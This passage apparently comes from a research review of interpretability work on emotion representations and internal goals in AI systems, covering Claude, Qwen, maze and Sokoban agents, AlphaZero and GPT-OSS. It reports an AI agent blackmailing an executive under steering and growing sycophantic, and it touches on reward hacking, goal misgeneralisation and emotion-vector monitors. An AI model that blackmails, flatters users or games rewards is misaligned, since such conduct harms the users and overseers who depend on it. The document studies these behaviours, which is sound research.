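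The effects also depended on the emotion. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the vectors do not work just by making the situation more unpleasant. Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding a lot made Alex reveal the affair to the entire company and so lose its leverage. Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail and made Alex express fewer moral reservations. These differences show that not every disturbance to the model makes it behave badly.

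Some evidence suggests that the "desperate" vector also affects the model's behavior without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues ran six variations of the blackmail prompt fifty times each. The vector tended to be more active on the variations that led to more blackmail, even before the model began reasoning about what to do. But with only six variations, many other differences between the prompts could explain this.

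Subtracting the "desperate" vector reduced blackmail to zero, but this doesn't show that the model's usual activation along that direction contributes to blackmail, because subtracting a fixed amount can do more than remove the signal. If the residual stream normally has a value of 3 along the direction in this scenario, subtracting 5 leaves −2, which might be typical of text about somebody at ease. The model may then have avoided blackmail because the researchers had pushed its activations toward unusual calm. They could test whether the usual activation contributes by setting the value to zero, or to its average over neutral text, and leaving everything else unchanged.

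It is also uncertain what the "desperate" vector represents, because desperate characters in fiction often break rules. In one of the stories used to compute it, a man waits outside a woman's office although one more attempt to contact her will get him arrested. In another, a researcher who is losing his laboratory sends copies of his project to his personal email. A vector computed from such stories could combine the emotion with a willingness to break rules, and removing patterns found in neutral dialogues would not separate the two. Researchers could test this by computing a second vector from stories in which desperate people follow the rules. If that vector increased blackmail just as much, the emotion itself would be the better explanation.

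Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally answered that people are good at seeing patterns in coincidences. With the "loving" vector added, it told the user, "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention." A developer who added the "calm" vector to prevent blackmail might therefore get a model that agrees too easily with its users.

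### Removing emotion directions from Qwen

Steering experiments need a comparison with changes of the same size in arbitrary directions. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, made this comparison for two small models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, which have about 0.5 and 3 billion adjustable weights. They computed vectors for eight emotions from labelled online comments, then removed these directions from the residual stream while the models classified tweets as positive or negative:

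h′ = h − βQQᵀh

Here h is the activation, and QQᵀh is the part of it that lies in the space spanned by the emotion vectors. β is the fraction of that part that is removed, so β = 1 removes all of it. The eight vectors add up to zero, so each can be computed from the other seven, and the space has only seven dimensions.

With β = 1, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy from 87.17 to 77.83 percent in the smaller model and from 87.50 to 77.83 percent in the larger one. Removing seven random dimensions lowered accuracy by less than one point. But the comparison was unfair because the residual stream has much larger values along the emotion directions than along random ones. Measured by squared size, removing the emotion directions changed 4.66 percent of the activation in the smaller model and 8.10 percent in the larger one, while random removal changed only 0.77 and 0.35 percent.

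Khan and colleagues therefore reduced β for each tweet until both changes were the same size. Removing the emotion directions then lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger one, or about 14 and 7 extra mistakes on their 600 tweets. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

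The matched test removed only about a fifth of the emotion component in the larger model and about two-fifths in the smaller one, so its small effects don't show that emotion directions hardly matter. The size of the change grows with the square of β, the fraction removed, and matching the random change in the larger model requires a β of roughly √(0.35 / 8.10), or 0.21. The test measures whether emotion directions matter more than random ones for a given amount of change, not how well the model would work without them.

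A simpler explanation for the result is that removing the directions for emotions such as joy, love, anger and sadness also removes much of the difference between positive and negative text. Between 41 and 67 percent of the direction that separates positive from negative text, again by squared size, lay within the emotion space, compared with about 1 percent or less for random spaces. Khan and colleagues conclude that their results do not establish "a uniquely emotional mechanism". A better control would be to remove seven directions that also carry much of the sentiment but come from a subject other than emotion, such as product ratings.

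The cleaning step also made a large difference in the Qwen study. Khan and colleagues combined their emotion vectors into a single direction running from negative to positive emotions and steered the models with it. Without cleaning, this direction changed the models' judgements less than the most effective of 50 random directions did. After the researchers removed the main pattern found in neutral text, it changed them more than any of the 50 did. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold without this step, so Claude's vectors may have been less contaminated before cleaning.

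### No sign of a lasting mood

The "desperate" vector responded to other people's despair, which it should not do if it recorded how Claude itself was doing. In the blackmail scenario, it first became highly active when Alex read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. Its activation rose again when Alex reasoned that only seven minutes remained, and fell when Alex moved on to answer a friendly message from the chief executive. This fits the earlier tests with two speakers, in which the vectors represented the emotions of any character.

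The researchers searched thoroughly enough for a lasting signal that their failure to find one is informative. The probe mentioned earlier had to identify which of fifteen emotions a character felt from the character's lines in five kinds of dialogue. Its accuracy was 71.3 percent when the character expressed the emotion, and between 76 and 83 percent when the character hid it, wrote a story about someone else or discussed other people. When the character chatted about a neutral topic, accuracy was only 38.6 percent, compared with 6.7 percent for guessing.

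The difference may come from how the researchers made the dialogues. For the neutral topics, they placed a description of the character's emotion before everyday dialogues that had nothing to do with it. For the other kinds, they gave a language model the character's emotion and had it write the lines. A secretly furious character may therefore have used slightly different words from a secretly sad one, and the probe could have learned these differences in wording. This would also explain why the passages of natural text that activated the probe most had so little to do with emotion.

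The researchers looked for hidden emotions by computing vectors from dialogues in which a character felt one emotion but displayed another. The vectors instead responded when people denied an emotion or avoided showing it. The "anger" vector was active when someone said "I am not angry" in circumstances that would make most people angry. In another test, the researchers gave the model a scene in which David's grandmother has died and a friend offers to help. David normally answered that he felt lost without his grandmother. When the researchers added the "sad" vector, he said, "I'm fine. I just need to be alone."

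Sofroniew and colleagues call these emotion deflection vectors. They seem to represent keeping one's composure as a way of behaving, rather than an emotion that the model stores but does not show. The "anger" version was active while Alex wrote its politely worded blackmail email, which might suggest concealed anger. But adding deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often Alex blackmailed anyone, and one would expect real anger to affect that. The vectors also had little in common with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions.

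The lack of a lasting signal limits how developers could use the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring them while a model is in use, so that a spike in desperation or panic prompts closer checks of its output. One advantage is that desperation can arise in many situations that a list of warning signs would miss. But a monitor would also react when Claude summarises a desperate email or writes a tragic story. To be useful, it would have to distinguish these cases from desperation about Claude's own task, which the vectors do not do.

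### What post-training changed

Developers pretrain a language model to predict text, then post-train it to act as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude before and after post-training by measuring the same emotion vectors just before its replies. After post-training, the vectors for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" were more active, and those for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" were less active. Post-training thus lowered both the valence and the arousal of the emotions that the model represented before replying.

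The change was much the same on neutral prompts as on emotionally challenging ones, with a correlation of 0.90 across the emotions. Post-training therefore seems to have changed Claude's general manner instead of teaching it to be gloomy about particular topics. When a user called Claude basically perfect, the earlier model said it was flattered, while the final one said that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". The researchers suggest that training Claude to avoid both flattery and hostility may have caused this change.

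The emotion representations probably come from pretraining. Before post-training, the model already had activation patterns and preferences between activities similar to the final model's, although the final model had a weaker preference for unsafe and misaligned activities. Hollowell's results also suggest this, since he found the emotional layout in a model with no assistant training. The comparison of the two Claude models assumes that each vector means the same thing in both. Sofroniew and colleagues think the similar patterns support this assumption, but they did not measure whether the directions had changed.

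### Is "emotion" the right word?

The dispute is about whether a representation that changes behaviour should be called an emotion of any kind. Nobody involved claims that the experiments show feelings. Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation in light of what matters to the individual and reorganising how the individual processes information and acts. They think neither function requires a body. On their view, a frightened crowd can have an emotion because its members' attention narrows and the group decides faster, although no single brain contains the crowd's fear.

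Goldenberg and Gross give Claude partial credit for interpretation, since it responds flexibly to the emotional significance of what it reads. But they find it suspicious that each emotion has one consistent vector. Brain studies have not found a reliable pattern of activity for each emotion, and the same emotion can look different across people and occasions. A consistent fear vector therefore looks to them more like knowledge of what the word "fear" means.

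This objection infers more from the vectors than they show. Each one is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average is a single result however much the individual cases vary. Averaging brain scans from many frightened people would also produce a single image, even if the scans differed widely. To test the objection, researchers would have to measure how much Claude's activations vary between stories about fear, and whether the variation depends on what the character is afraid of.

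Goldenberg and Gross make a stronger case about the second function. They want evidence that an emotion representation changes attention, processing speed and the likelihood of different responses, and that these changes last for a while. The blackmail and reward-hacking results provide some evidence on the likelihood of responses, so describing Claude's vectors as merely modulating output, as they do, understates the findings. They also say that adding "desperate" while suppressing "calm" raised the blackmail rate to 72 percent, but adding "desperate" was enough by itself. The experiments did not test attention or speed. Each pass through the network takes a fixed number of steps, but researchers could test speed by counting how many words of reasoning Claude writes before it acts, with and without the "afraid" vector.

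Sofroniew and colleagues question whether an emotion has to persist. A person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence because the brain maintains the state, whereas a transformer can look back at the news when it becomes relevant. They also reject the objection that Claude is only playing a character. The model works by playing that character, so whatever shapes the character's decisions also shapes what the model does.

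Sofroniew and colleagues also give a practical reason for using emotion words. They say that calling the model "desperate" refers to a measurable pattern with known effects, and that people who refuse to use such terms may overlook important behaviour. This is a good reason to use the terms, but they also create expectations that the evidence does not support. Someone who hears that Claude is desperate, for example, may expect it to stay reckless for the rest of the conversation. Researchers could test this by giving Claude an impossible programming task, then an unrelated one on which it could also cheat, and comparing how often it cheats on the second task with how often it does so after an easy first task. If it cheated more after the impossible task, removing that task from the text Claude can look back at would show whether the effect depended on rereading it.

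## Finding goals inside agents trained to play games

Goals are easier to study in agents that play simple games than in language models because researchers choose what earns a reward and can move the target after training to see where the agent goes. Two of the best-studied examples are a network that steers a mouse through mazes and one that solves the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Cheese or corner

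In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to move a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. At each step, the network received a picture of the maze and moved the mouse up, down, left or right, or kept it still. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the game. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these networks, which has 3.5 million weights. During its training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner of the maze.

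Mini and colleagues then put the cheese elsewhere and ran the network in 5,239 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a point they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes. In many of the others it walked competently to the top right, and in some it reached neither place.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in unfamiliar conditions but appears to pursue something other than what earned the reward. A mouse that kept bumping into walls would show a different failure, which Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralisation.

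To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R η(R) p(τ | R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d η(d) p(τ | d)

In the first, R is a possible goal, η(R) is how plausible that goal is beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent with this goal would take the path. In the second, d is any fixed rule for choosing moves, useful or not. If the agent earns little reward but the first number is higher than the second, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of over 99.9 percent that a policy heading for the target's old position was pursuing a goal. For a policy that had memorised one path and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was about 7 percent.

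This definition depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. Several descriptions of the goal can also fit the same behaviour. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always against a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. To test whether it had learned to go right or to go to the wall, they made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times.

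The agent also had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was there made no discernible difference. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin. A researcher who found the critic's estimate inside the network and took it for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

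More varied training helps. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the mazes, the network still used location as a guide unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its largest regret on any level, where regret is the best reward available minus the reward the agent gets. Suppose one training maze in 1,000 has its cheese outside the corner, and an agent that always goes to the corner loses 10 points there. This lowers its average reward by only 0.01 points per maze, so training to maximise average reward may never correct the behaviour. But the agent's regret in that maze is 10, so minimising the largest regret requires changing the behaviour. The paper proves that, in its formal setting,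 approximately minimising the largest regret rules out goal misgeneralisation, while approximately maximising average reward does not. In grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust, although they did not always find a policy that minimised the largest regret.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues searched a layer about halfway through the maze network for neurons that track the cheese's location. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of neurons, for a total of 32,768 activations. They compared activations across mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

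To test whether the network uses these channels, they then copied the channels' activations from one maze into the network as it ran on another. This changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in each maze of the pair, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect this choice mainly by carrying information about where the cheese is.

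A broader measure gave a weaker result. Across all the open squares in 30 mazes, copying the channels from a maze with randomly placed cheese changed move probabilities by 1.26 percent on average, compared with 0.88 percent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. So the cheese channels probably carry other information too, such as where the walls are. Most squares offer no choice between cheese and corner, which would make the effect of the cheese's position harder to see in this average.

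In one experiment, Mini and colleagues changed a single activation. They picked a square in the maze, found the matching neuron in channel 55 and set its value to 5.5. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

They measured the effect with a score for the shortest path to the chosen square, after removing the cheese from the maze:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

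Each p is the probability that the network makes the right move at one step of the path, and n is the number of steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged over all the squares was 0.647 after an edit to channel 55 and 0.695 after a smaller edit to all 11 channels. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3 percent chance of walking the whole path without a detour, and 0.695 means 2.6 percent. The chance of arriving eventually may be much higher, because a mouse that takes a wrong step can turn back.

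The method worked less well for squares far from the route between the start and the top right corner, and it could not draw the mouse to some squares at all. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that other parts of the network must also track the cheese. This is plausible, but real cheese may also produce a more complex pattern in the 11 channels than one raised value. Researchers could separate these explanations by copying the channels' full activations from a maze with cheese on the chosen square and comparing the effect with that of moving the cheese there.

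### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers also computed a "cheese vector". They recorded the layer's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without it:

c = a(with cheese) − a(without cheese)

Subtracting c at the starting square must work, because a(with cheese) − c is exactly a(without cheese). The useful test is to subtract the same vector after the mouse has moved. Doing so substantially lowered the probability of moving towards the cheese across the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding the vector had no effect on that probability.

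The vector seems to represent cheese at a particular place, and subtracting it seems to hide the cheese from the rest of the network without changing how the network responds to cheese in general. In most of the examples that Mini and colleagues show, subtracting the vector had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the vector represented how strongly the network favours cheese, it should work wherever the cheese is, and adding it should make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese.

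The researchers also computed a vector for the top right corner. They altered a maze so that the mouse could get further into the corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to, which was the reverse of the pattern for the cheese vector. Adding the corner vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects.

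### What kind of goal is this?

Mini and colleagues call the network's goals redundant because many channels encode the position of the cheese, and distributed because no single channel fully controls where the mouse goes. They also call the goals context-dependent, because the layout of the maze affects whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner.

To test this last point, the researchers tried to predict from three distances whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. The most informative distance was between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9 percent, while leaving out either of the other two lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The mouse was more likely to reach cheese close to where the cheese had been in training.

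The other two distances were from the decision square to the cheese, measured along the path and in a straight line. Only the path distance should affect an agent that plans its route efficiently, but Mini and colleagues found that the mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even if the path was no shorter. They concluded that seeing the cheese nearby activates the goal. The evidence is mixed, since they compared 13 networks trained with cheese regions of different sizes, and the straight-line effect was absent or reversed in 4 of them.

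The behaviour could also come from a single set of preferences, without the network switching between goals. The agent might weigh the cheese and the corner by distance, much as a shopper who prefers one bakery will settle for another if it is much closer. Both explanations are compatible with predicting the mouse's choice from distances.

The cheese channels are better evidence of a goal than DeepMind's "goal neuron", which was active mainly after the agent had arrived and which the team never edited while the agent was running. But the mouse sometimes ignored the edited activation, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, so the channels do not represent its destination. A high value in channel 55 marks a place where the mouse might go, and something else in the network determines whether it goes there. The experiments also do not show that the network predicts where its moves will lead,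 which it would have to do to represent a goal internally.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Better evidence of prediction comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on levels with four boxes. Unlike PlaNet, the network has no separate model of the game, but it runs its three layers three times before each move and carries their activations over to the next move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 percent of the test levels at the easiest of three difficulties.

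Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They argued that an agent that plans should cope with new levels, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has more time, and their network did all three. But an agent might do the same by following good rules of thumb without planning, so other researchers looked for the plan itself.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two kinds of probe on a network of this type. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

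To find out whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" at squares along the short route, and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a trial as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates in percent, along with those for random vectors of similar size:

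| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can push the agent onto the only other route. Their results varied greatly from one vector to the next. The probes' vectors were much more reliable, so the agent's behaviour depends on the information the probes detect.

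The levels in this test were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their box probe predicted at least 90 percent of the box moves that the agent made 50 steps later. Editing the network to push a box in a chosen new direction worked 49.3 percent of the time, and often failed when the new direction would have trapped the box. When the researchers counted any of the three other directions as a success, the rate rose to 82.5 percent. Edits to the agent's own planned moves succeeded only 20.7 percent of the time by this looser standard. This suggests the agent mainly plans where the boxes will go and works out its own steps from that.

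The agent also behaves as if it needs time to finish a plan. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improved by 0.96 points per step on their accuracy measure during these circles, compared with 0.60 at matching moments in other games. When they made the agent wait for six steps before its first move, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

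### How the network builds a plan

It turned out to be unnecessary to combine the values of many neurons, as the probes did. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the network's hidden state and found 59 that represent future moves, which they call path channels. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a neuron has a high value if the agent is going to push a box right from that neuron's square. Editing the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended 86.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than editing along the 2024 probe's direction. For the channels that represent the agent's own moves, the rate was 53.2 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for the probe. The researchers think the probes had also given weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan.

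So in this network, individual neurons are a better guide than a direction fitted across many of them. The architecture may help explain this, because its units have separate gates, like those in the network with the sentiment neuron, and each position in a channel corresponds to a square on the board.

The plan also lasts from one move to the next. When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute their values from the current board, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. These results support the claim about a lasting state, one of the four set out earlier, which the experiments on Claude's emotion vectors did not support.

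By examining the weights between path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how the network constructs a route. In a simplified example, a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. The agent has to push the box right from squares 1 to 5, and the "right" channel fills in like this:

| | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
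| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one update | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

First, the weights that take the board as input activate the channel at the box and beside the target. Other weights then copy each activation to the neighbouring square, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two parts of the route meet. A negative contribution at the target stops the route from running past it. Separate weights connect channels for different directions, so the route can turn a corner.

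If there is a wall on square 4, the network puts a negative value there. The same copying weights carry that value back along the route towards the box, which erases the failed plan and lets another replace it. When there are two possible routes for the same box, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers removed the weights that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

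The researchers also used this account to improve the agent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, where routes are short. They multiplied the copying weights by 1.4, which keeps longer routes stable, and the network then solved a 40-by-40 level. They also found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points.

### From a plan to a goal

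A plan is a sequence of future actions, whereas a goal is an outcome that explains why the agent chooses one sequence over another. The "right" channel in the example shows that the agent will push the box five squares to the right. An agent trying to put boxes on targets and an agent trying to put them next to walls might both have this plan if the target were beside a wall. Their plans would differ only if the target moved.

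In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path channels resemble a value function, which estimates how good an action would be in a given situation. Targets contribute positive values, obstacles contribute negative ones, and the network passes both along the route before it selects a direction. On this basis, they say they have found a mesa-optimiser, an agent that learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning.

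The claim is in tension with earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues on the same kind of network. In 2024, they tried to train a probe to read the value of each plan and failed. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later description of path channels explains why such a probe might fail. The agent loses 0.1 points for each extra step, but the values in the path channels do not fall as a route gets longer. The network usually picks the shorter of two routes simply because that route connects the box and target first.

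The Sokoban agent fits the definition of an internally represented goal better than the maze network does. It represents where the targets are, its copying weights predict where a push will move a box, and it drops routes that run into obstacles. But it lacks a general way of comparing outcomes. Its preference for boxes on targets seems to lie mostly in fixed weights that start a route at each target, so there may be no neuron whose activation measures how much the agent favours that outcome. This would make the goal harder to find by recording activations, even in a network whose plans are easy to read.

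A further experiment could combine these studies with the maze experiment by placing every target in training beside a red wall. The agent might then learn to start its routes from red walls rather than from targets. Moving the targets away from the walls after training would show whether the path channels reveal this mistaken goal before the agent's first push.

Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in an agent playing a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban is unusually convenient for studying plans because a plan can be drawn on the board, one arrow per square. A plan to negotiate a contract has no such layout, so researchers would not know in advance which neurons to compare with which future events.

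### How AlphaZero evaluates positions

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself. One output of its network estimates how good a position is, and a separate search program uses these estimates to compare possible moves. Part of the planning therefore happens outside the network, as in PlaNet.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for many human chess concepts, from passed pawns to the overall evaluation of a position. Many of the concepts were easier to predict from the network's internal layers than from its input, so the network had computed relevant information about them. The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from sets of these concepts. Early in training, the evaluations mainly followed material, meaning which pieces each side has. King safety and piece mobility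 became important only relatively late.

These results show which features of a position correlate with a high evaluation, but McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes do not show causation. Human concepts may also not cover everything the network has learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes extracting concepts from AlphaZero that do not appear in human games, and having four top grandmasters study examples of them. A researcher who looked only for familiar concepts would have missed these, and might also miss an unfamiliar goal.

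A concept can strongly affect the evaluation without being a goal in itself. AlphaZero might value a safe king only because it helps to win, or it might have come to value safe kings even when they do not help. Langosco and colleagues saw an example of the second possibility in a maze game where an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. The agent had trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When keys outnumbered chests, it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. An equivalent test for AlphaZero would check whether it overrates positions where the king is safe but the game is lost.

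## Looking for goals inside language models

A language model may represent a goal for three reasons. The goal may be stated in the prompt, as when a user tells a chatbot to sell an old car for as much as possible. It may belong to a character. If the user asks for a story about a car thief, the model has to represent the thief's goal to write what he does next. Or the goal may come from training. If training happened to reward the model for selling loans, it might steer every conversation about cars towards loans, even when nothing in the text hints at them. Most of the evidence so far concerns goals in prompts and the goals of characters.

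### The goals of characters

People usually write to achieve something, so a model can predict text better if it infers what the writer wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models sometimes form rough representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's likely author, and of other people the text mentions, and that these representations influence what the models write.

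Andreas illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, A, others believe a different set, B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labeling the articles by author. In new articles, a linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. When he started the network from the average activation for A-type articles, it generated A-type statements 89 percent of the time.

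The network believes neither A nor B, since it will write as any of the authors. Similarly, a model that represents a thief's goal need not share it. But the encyclopedia's authors differ in their beliefs, not their goals. Andreas addresses goals more directly when he interprets the sentiment neuron as representing a reviewer's intention to praise or criticise a product, although a neuron that only tracked the review's tone would also fit those recordings.

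Andreas also suggests a way to tell beliefs from desires inside an agent. A belief depends on what the agent has observed, while a desire is independent of those observations but helps predict what the agent does. By this standard, a goal stated in a model's prompt looks more like a belief about the task.

### A language model in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a goal of this kind. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map with one token per square and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The maps ranged from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 squares and from open floors to mazes. A search algorithm worked out the best moves, and the researchers counted how often the model chose one of them.

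It always did on open floors, but only 66.6 percent of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model therefore had no fixed preference for one part of the map, unlike the mouse that had learned to head for the top right corner.

The model always fetched the key first when a locked door blocked the way. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of games, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. This is the study's only hint that training influenced the model's behaviour, and an association with keys falls well short of a goal of collecting them.

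### What the probes recovered

The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the residual stream at the three tokens just before the model began to reason. Each probe received the activation and the coordinates of one square, and classified the square as a wall, open floor, the agent, the goal or outside the map. A small neural network probe was right about 70 percent of the time. On 11-by-11 maps it was right 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe.

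The better probe found 83 to 99 percent of the goal squares, depending on map size, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as goals. Its single best guess was less than two squares from the goal on average, even on the largest maps. It was worse at finding walls.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model stores the map in a non-linear way. But their linear probe would probably have failed in any case. For each label, it computes a score of the form

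score = w · h + ax + by + c

where h is the activation, x and y are the square's coordinates, and training sets w, a, b and c. Changing h raises or lowers the score of every square by the same amount. The probe therefore cannot rank a square in the top left highest for "goal" in one game and a square in the bottom right highest in another, relative to a label such as "open floor". This would be true even if two entries in the residual stream simply held the goal's row and column. The neural network does better because it can combine h with x and y. To find out whether the position is stored linearly, one would train a linear probe to output the row and column from the activation alone.

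After the model had written out its reasoning, the map that probes reconstructed from its activations became less accurate, dropping from 75 to 60 percent, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A decoder trained to predict the next ten moves all at once got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent afterwards. For sequences of five moves or more, the earlier activations were more informative. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the map towards the immediate choice. Another possibility is that the written reasoning names the next move, and the decoder detects traces of those words.

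The evidence for longer plans is weak. Before the model reasoned, the decoder predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of games, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses among four directions. But a route to a goal often needs only two directions, such as right and down, and random guesses between those two would be right 3.1 percent of the time.

The probes also suggested why the model made mistakes. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers infer that many errors come from the model representing the map imprecisely rather than from failing to pursue the goal. This is plausible, but some wrong moves will be right on any map with the goal slightly out of place. Shifting the agent and the goal at random by similar distances would show how often this happens by chance.

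### When the goal is already in the text

The prompt gave the goal's position, so a probe that recovers the position might be reading little more than a copy of the prompt. The copy is still informative, because the model had to carry the position from the map to the tokens where the probes found it. But the model might not use this copy, since it can attend to the map directly whenever it chooses a move.

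Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing activations with ones from a map where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kind of token where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer, either at the map's tokens or at the token just before the move. Both effects are unsurprising, because replacing every layer at the map's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different map, and replacing every layer just before the move copies the other run's decision. The study therefore shows that the goal's position can be decoded at the probed tokens, but not that the model uses it there.

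Tools that describe activations in words have a similar problem, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. The tool may reconstruct the text around an activation and base its description on that text. One remedy is to give identical prompts to models with different training. The paper uses models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. If the descriptions differ between two such models given the same prompt, the prompt cannot explain the difference.

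*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a related method that uses a language model, the oracle, trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers give the oracle the difference between the other model's activations on the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, so its answers should reflect what the fine-tuning changed rather than what the prompt contains.

### Reward-prediction errors

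Reinforcement learning trains an agent by comparing what it expected with what it got. The usual measure is the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γ × (best value available next) − (current estimate)

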